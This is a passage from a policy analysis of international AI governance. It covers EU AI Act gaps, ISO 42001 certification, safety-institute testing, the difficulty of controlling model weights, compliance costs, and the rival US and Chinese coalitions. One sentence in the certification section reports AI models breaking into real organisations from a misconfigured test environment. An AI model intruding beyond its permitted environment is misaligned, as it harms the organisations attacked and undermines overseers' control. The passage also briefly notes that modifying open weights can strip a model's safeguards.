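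OpenAI took at least 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach after documenting it. The EU deadline would have been much shorter, but the report would have gone to European authorities, not Australian ones. It is also doubtful whether the EU's AI Act covers such a case, because it applies mainly once a company puts a model on the European market and exempts research and testing before that, which is when the incidents of 2026 happened. The code asks its signatories to manage risks during development too, but the Commission's powers over a model that nobody has offered in Europe are uncertain.

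Other parts of the Act have been postponed. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 moved the duties for high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants, to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products to August 2028, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Commission had proposed the delay largely because the technical standards companies would need were not ready. A government that plans to rely on standards therefore needs them to be ready before its law takes effect.

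### Whether developers take EU practice abroad

Some companies have withheld or delayed AI products in Europe. Google left the EU out when it opened its chatbot Bard to 180 countries and territories in May 2023, then added it in July. Meta announced in 2024 that it would not release its multimodal Llama models in the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The licence for those models excluded users based there. Apple postponed its AI features for European iPhones until 2025. Most of these companies were worried about privacy or competition law, so we can infer little about safety testing from the delays. Several lasted less than a year, which suggests that the European market is usually too valuable to abandon.

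Evidence that developers have adopted EU safety practice worldwide is weaker. The main American developers each apply a single safety framework to their models wherever they sell them, which looks like the Brussels effect. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their first frameworks before the EU's code existed, and California has required large frontier developers to publish such frameworks since January 2026. A company that uses the same framework everywhere may therefore be responding to the EU's code, to California's law, or to neither.

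Governments can adopt EU rules even where companies do not. Like EU law, South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on high-impact uses and requires some foreign companies to appoint a local representative. But its government promised not to impose fines for at least a year, so enforcement may not yet be similar.

### What a management certificate covers

Companies that want to show customers they handle AI responsibly can have an outside auditor certify them under ISO/IEC 42001, a standard published in December 2023. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI* had found early AI standards from ISO and IEC but little oversight or certification. Amazon's cloud business announced its certificate in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025. A 2025 standard sets requirements for the auditors. Large customers can ask for a certificate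 in a contract, which gives suppliers a commercial reason to get one even where no law requires it.

The standard covers how an organisation manages AI. An auditor checks whether the organisation has a policy, assigns clear responsibilities, assesses risks, keeps records and corrects its mistakes. The standard sets no limit on a model's capabilities and requires no particular test for hacking or biological weapons. A developer that decided a model was too dangerous to sell could earn a certificate, and so could a developer that documented its reasons for accepting the same risk. A certificate may also cover only some of a company's products.

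Anthropic had held its certificate for more than a year when its models began breaking into real organisations from a misconfigured test environment in April 2026. This doesn't prove that the auditor made a mistake, because reviewing a company's procedures doesn't mean examining each test environment. Good procedures still make errors less likely and help a company learn from them.

Aviation assesses a government's oversight separately from the safety of airlines and aircraft. ICAO points out that a serious finding against a government does not necessarily mean that a particular airline is unsafe. Aircraft have their own certificates of airworthiness, which are based on engineers' examination of the design and the machine. AI has management audits but no accepted equivalent of the airworthiness certificate, because no test can yet show that a model is safe.

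Companies also face too many standards. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 AI and AI-related standards and reports that companies are unsure which to follow and whom to hire to check their compliance. This makes it easier for a developer to choose an undemanding standard and advertise compliance with it.

### The network of AI safety institutes

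Better tests could come from the international network of AI safety institutes, which launched in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the network renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which better describes what it does.

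The institutes run the same tests on the same models and compare their results. Their first exercise, on one of Meta's Llama models, showed that small differences in test setup could change a model's score. Another, in ten languages including Swahili and Telugu, showed that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English and that people still had to check the software that graded the answers. A later exercise tested AI agents for data leaks, fraud and hacking.

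This work is slow but useful, because if a test gives different answers in Singapore and London, neither government can safely rely on the other's results. Kenya's membership also gives African testers a role in designing the methods. But the network has no power to make a developer submit a model or to keep one off the market. Its methods are like an aviation standard that no country yet requires airlines to meet before landing.

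### Model weights have no port of entry

Countries can enforce standards on aircraft when they land, on ships when they dock, and on most international payments through the regulated banks that handle them. Model weights are harder to control this way because they are a file, and even a very large model can fit on an ordinary portable drive. Once one person in a country has a copy, everyone else there can copy it without anything crossing the border again.

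Customs officers could not reliably recognise the file either. Software can calculate a short digital fingerprint that identifies an exact copy, but compressing the model or training it slightly further changes the fingerprint.

The EU's rules show how hard it is to regulate modified models. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model the size of Kimi K2.5, that would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations. Removing a model's safeguards can take a tiny fraction of that, so someone who makes a model more dangerous this way would usually fall below the threshold. A lower threshold would impose those duties on thousands of harmless hobbyists and still miss anyone who worked in secret.

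Governments can still check models at a few other points. The best is before the developer publishes the weights, but only the developer's home state can reliably compel it to comply. The EU can fine a foreign company with European sales to protect, but a company that gives its model away and has no European business has little to lose. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face could refuse untested models, though users could turn to a site in another country. Cloud providers could also refuse to run them, but customers could still use their own hardware.

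Regulated users are a more promising place to start. Kenya's central bank, for example, could forbid the banks it supervises from running any model without an accepted test report, and its inspectors already visit those banks. Developers that wanted to sell to them would then have a reason to get their models tested, although a criminal running a model on a rented server still would not.

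## What would bring non-aligned states in

Some states stay out of AI agreements because they could not carry out the duties, and others because they do not want to carry them out. Money and training help only in the first case, and outsiders have trouble telling the two cases apart. A government that never reports an incident may have nobody to write the report, or it may prefer to keep the incident quiet. Other governments could find out which is true by funding a reporting office and checking whether it sends any reports.

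### What it costs to comply

The first AI safety institutes had very different budgets. Britain gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became AISI. Canada promised its institute C$50 million over five years, and the US Congress allowed up to $10 million for the American one in 2024. But these institutes study the most capable models, and most states do not need to do that research.

A state that only uses AI has to receive warnings at any hour, investigate break-ins, understand other people's test reports and write its duties into law. Keeping a contact point open all 168 hours of the week takes at least 4.2 people working 40 hours each, or about six allowing for holidays. The estimate below uses illustrative staff numbers and salaries. It assumes that each person costs an average of $50,000 a year, including training and an office, and it uses 2025 chip prices.

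| Need | Minimum | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response | Six people at the contact point and six investigators | $600,000 |
| Evaluators | Five people | $250,000 |
| Legal staff | Three people | $150,000 |
| Computing power | One server with eight H100s, replaced every four years, and its electricity | About $75,000 |
| Total | 20 people and one server | About $1.1 million |

Governments recently promised the ozone fund $360 million in new money for three years, which would be enough to pay for such offices in about 110 states.

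Evaluators would be the hardest staff to keep, because an AI company could pay them several times as much. Scholefield and colleagues report a proposal for regional safety institutes to serve states without their own. If ten states shared five evaluators and a server, each would save about $290,000 a year. They could also share the cost of testing larger models. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. At four bits per parameter, it needs 1,400 gigabytes of memory, which would take three of these servers and cost about $750,000.

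Donors could equip testers without helping anyone to train a dangerous model, since eight H100s would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations at the speed Scher and colleagues assume. But researchers in poorer countries want far more computing power than eight H100s provide. *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations* (Mills, 2026) reports an estimate by the UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill that researchers and developers across Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 GPUs. If a donor sent another 1,000 H100s to a single site, those chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 12 days.

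Even the small offices have no clear source of funding. The UN advisory body that counted the excluded states also proposed a Global Fund for AI, but in September 2026 Mills questioned whether it would ever receive any money. Helping developing countries build AI skills and capacity is popular, and more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on it in 2024, but the resolution is not binding.

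### What Washington and Beijing offer

The United States launched Pax Silica with a few allies in December 2025 to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI. By late June 2026, its members were 20 countries and the EU (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). Its founding declaration is not binding (infoLibre, *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica*). Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, has said the United States must make its systems "the global default" (Hudson Institute). He also presents the initiative as an alternative to the UN's Global Digital Compact (XYZ, *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*).

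Safety rules are not part of the offer. In June, 35 signatories endorsed a declaration on the opportunities of AI, promising to promote regulation that favours innovation, according to ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026). Helberg said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 is more specific about security. The United States signed it with Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories agree to protect sensitive technologies from theft and illicit transfer, and to protect the ports, power supplies and networks that AI depends on. They also plan five working groups, on innovation policy, the use of AI in key sectors, supply chains, security hubs, and security and resilience. The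 full text, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) published, does not require anyone to test a model, report an AI incident to other states or limit training. A government could therefore honour the whole declaration and still let its companies release untested models. Protecting software from theft could still keep a dangerous model's weights away from criminals, and the group on security and resilience might take up testing later.

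China's rival offer is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Its agreement had 29 original signatories, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), and eight more states signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Any state can apply, and the agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. The legal scholar Magliveras (2026) explains that WAICO will set members' fees using the Universal Postal Union's system, which has a special fee class for the least developed countries.

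WAICO's functions are to match members that need AI with suppliers, train people, coordinate rules and technical standards, and encourage open-source development. One of its purposes is to address AI risks together, but none of the functions that Magliveras lists requires members to test models, report incidents or limit training. SESEC questions how an organisation whose members mostly have limited technical abilities will balance building capacity with setting standards. China is also offering developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses, according to Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing. Divided equally among the 134 members of the G77, the developing countries' group at the UN, that would be about 37 places each.

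The open-source offer gives members less than it seems to, because non-members can download the same published models. China also could not withdraw a model that a state had already downloaded, even if that state broke a safety rule. It could attach conditions only to continuing help, such as servers and engineers.

### How competition lets a state avoid safety duties

A state that can choose between two suppliers may turn down any offer that comes with a safety duty. Suppose a state values the American offer at 5 and the Chinese offer at 4, and a safety duty would lower the value of an offer by 2. If only the American offer carries the duty, its value falls to 3, and the state would do better to accept the Chinese offer.

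| Who requires the duty | If it must choose one offer | If it can take both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Takes the American offer, no duty | Takes both, no duty |
| Only the United States | Takes the Chinese offer, no duty | Takes both and accepts the duty |
| Both | Takes the American offer and accepts the duty | Takes both and accepts the duty |

Suppose the American offer is worth 5 to a state and the Chinese offer is worth 4, but only the United States requires a safety duty, which lowers the value of its offer by 2. If the state must choose one offer, it avoids the duty by choosing China, because the American offer is then worth only 3. If it can take both, it does better to accept the duty than to lose the American offer. Requiring states to choose a side can therefore lead them to avoid safety duties they would otherwise accept.

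Kazakhstan is the only state on both The National's June list of Pax Silica members and SESEC's August list of WAICO members. More than 100 UN members are on neither list. But belonging to both groupings may become harder. Pax Silica's members promise to reduce excessive dependencies, including on China, according to Focus Taiwan. China's foreign ministry says it opposes closed, exclusive groupings (VOA). China's ambassador in Washington has invited the United States to join WAICO (UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico ahead of APEC summit*). China risks little by inviting it, because the United States is unlikely to accept.

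Washington could make states choose and still get its duty accepted if its offer were valuable enough. If the American offer were worth 7 instead of 5, it would beat the Chinese one even with the duty attached. That may already be true for states that want large numbers of advanced chips, which China cannot yet supply. A state that mainly wants a good model for its hospitals can use a free Chinese one. If both governments required the same duty, neither would have to outbid the other to get it accepted.

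### Five inducements

A state has a continuing reason to keep its promises if the supplier has to renew the state's benefit, but it loses that reason once it has received the whole benefit. Other governments found this out when North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

| Inducement | Who can supply it | Is the promise credible? | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to models | American and Chinese developers | Weak for hosted models; open weights are permanent | Somewhat if hosted, much more with open weights |
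| Chips | Mainly the United States and its allies | Depends on politics | Yes, in large numbers |
| Money | Rich states and companies | Only if donors keep paying | Little, if they pay for staff |
| Voting rights | The agreement's members | Strong once in a treaty | No, unless voters weaken the rules |
| Protection in an incident | Developers and states with investigators | Unproven | Little |

Hosted access suits a safety agreement best when both sides limit their power over it. The developer keeps the weights and can stop serving a customer who uses the model for hacking. But a ministry will hesitate to depend on a service that a foreign government can cut off in a trade dispute. A contract could therefore require several months' notice before service ends and allow immediate suspension only for serious misuse.

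States that want their own AI industry value chips, but access to chips currently depends more on political loyalty than on safety. The United States eased its restrictions on chips for the United Arab Emirates after the Emirates' support in the Iran conflict, according to a July 2026 headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. A safety agreement could instead offer time on chips in a monitored data centre. Researchers would get the computing power, and the operator could stop a forbidden training run. This would not satisfy India or Pakistan, which want to build AI on their own terms.

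Money works best for states that lack the means to comply, because donors can fund specific posts each year and check that they are filled. It would do little to persuade a government that objects to the rules. India would probably reject a training limit that froze the current ranking of countries in AI, even if someone else paid for its inspectors. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, suggests that states with different rules could aim for equivalent security and accountability. India could then use its own testing methods if they caught the same dangers.

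Giving non-aligned states a vote takes some control from the other members but no money. WAICO already gives its members a vote. Its Council tries to reach consensus and otherwise decides by two thirds of the members present and voting, provided that two thirds of all members attend. If all 38 founding members ratified, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of those could pass a decision, with or without China. China would still have more influence than its single vote gives it, because it hosts the organisation and leads its members in AI. A safety agreement could also give every member an equal vote on what an incident report must contain. The superpowers are less likely to accept equal votes on a training threshold.

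Protection in an incident is the most promising of the five. It could include a prompt warning, investigators, emergency access to defensive models and compensation. States without incident teams need this help most. They can get it in time only if they have a contact point, which gives them a reason to comply.

But suppliers have yet to show that they would keep such a promise. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Australia, a close American ally, about the Medicare intrusion. VOA reported that the incident channel between the United States and China was still not working in mid-November. Governments would have to agree on contacts in advance and hold drills.

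Members could reserve investigators and compensation for one another, but they should send warnings to all states, since attackers can use an unpatched server in one state to attack others.

### Penalties and the rival supplier

How credible a penalty is depends on whether the state can find another supplier. The United States can credibly threaten to withhold chips because Huawei makes too few to replace Nvidia's. Malaysia's quick compliance with the November chip rule shows how much host states depend on American supply. Withholding chips also keeps dangerous capability from spreading, at least until the state finds another source.

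A state cut off from supplies can find alternatives faster than the punishing government expects. Liu gives the example of Japan, which restricted exports of chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019. South Korea responded by developing its own suppliers. Few non-aligned states could build a chip industry, but many could buy chips from China as its industry grows.

Withholding models is a weaker threat and could make the world less safe. A bank that lost access to an American model could switch to a Chinese open-weight model the same week, and nobody outside the bank could then monitor how it used the model.

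Penalties also cause resentment, even among states that join. The article that infoLibre republished from the French outlet Mediapart calls the EU's entry into Pax Silica advanced "vassalage". Xi Jinping appealed to similar resentment when he opened China's AI conference in July with a warning against applying national security too broadly to AI. The Business Times' *Waico* interprets this as a criticism of American policy. A government that feels bullied may sign an agreement and then report as little as possible.

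A grey list would probably cause less damage than a trade ban if it focused on states that had received help and still refused to report. Other members could suspend those states' votes or their claim to compensation. Neither penalty would drive a state to another chip supplier or leave its neighbours without warnings.

### One country and three offers

An imaginary country hosts American data centres with 20,000 H100s. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, a developer could use these chips to train a model with 10²⁶ operations in about two months. The country has no frontier developer of its own, and its banks and ministries run a Chinese open-weight model on their own servers.

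Incident reporting would cost the country $1 million a year, and requiring a test report for every model its banks and ministries use would cost another $1 million. A training limit would cost it $40 million a year if developers could move their work to rival hosts, or $5 million if those hosts had the same limit. These figures and the values of the offers below are invented.

| Offer | Value per year | Duty it would accept |
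|---|---|---|
| American: chips for new data centres | $100 million | Checking who rents the chips, at a cost of $5 million |
| Chinese: WAICO membership, a vote and training places | $4 million | None, because the offer requires none |
| Safety agreement: paid staff, a vote on reporting rules, monitored computing time and help in an incident | $10 million | Incident reporting and test reports |

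The country would accept the American offer even if it also had to spend $15 million a year on replacing the Chinese model and give up WAICO's benefits, because it would still gain $76 million. The customer checks would help reveal large training runs, especially if the data centres also reported how much computing power each customer used, as researchers cited by Scholefield and colleagues recommend. But the United States would have used some of its influence to make the country change suppliers without getting any models tested.

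Under the safety agreement, a non-aligned country using a Chinese model could keep it if the model passed the tests. A regional institute could run the tests without the developer's permission because the model's weights are public. If the model failed, the government could order banks and ministries to stop using it, though private users would still have their copies.

The country would refuse a training limit under the safety agreement as long as rival hosts had none, because it would lose $40 million in business and gain only $10 million in benefits. If the rivals adopted the limit too, all three duties would cost the country $7 million, and it would accept. A minimum participation clause could delay the limit until the main competing hosts, such as Malaysia and the Gulf states, had joined.

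The United States could get the limit accepted sooner by making acceptance a condition for getting the chips. The country would gain $36 million a year even after replacing the Chinese model and leaving WAICO. But the United States would then have to ask other countries to enforce a limit that it rejects for its own developers.
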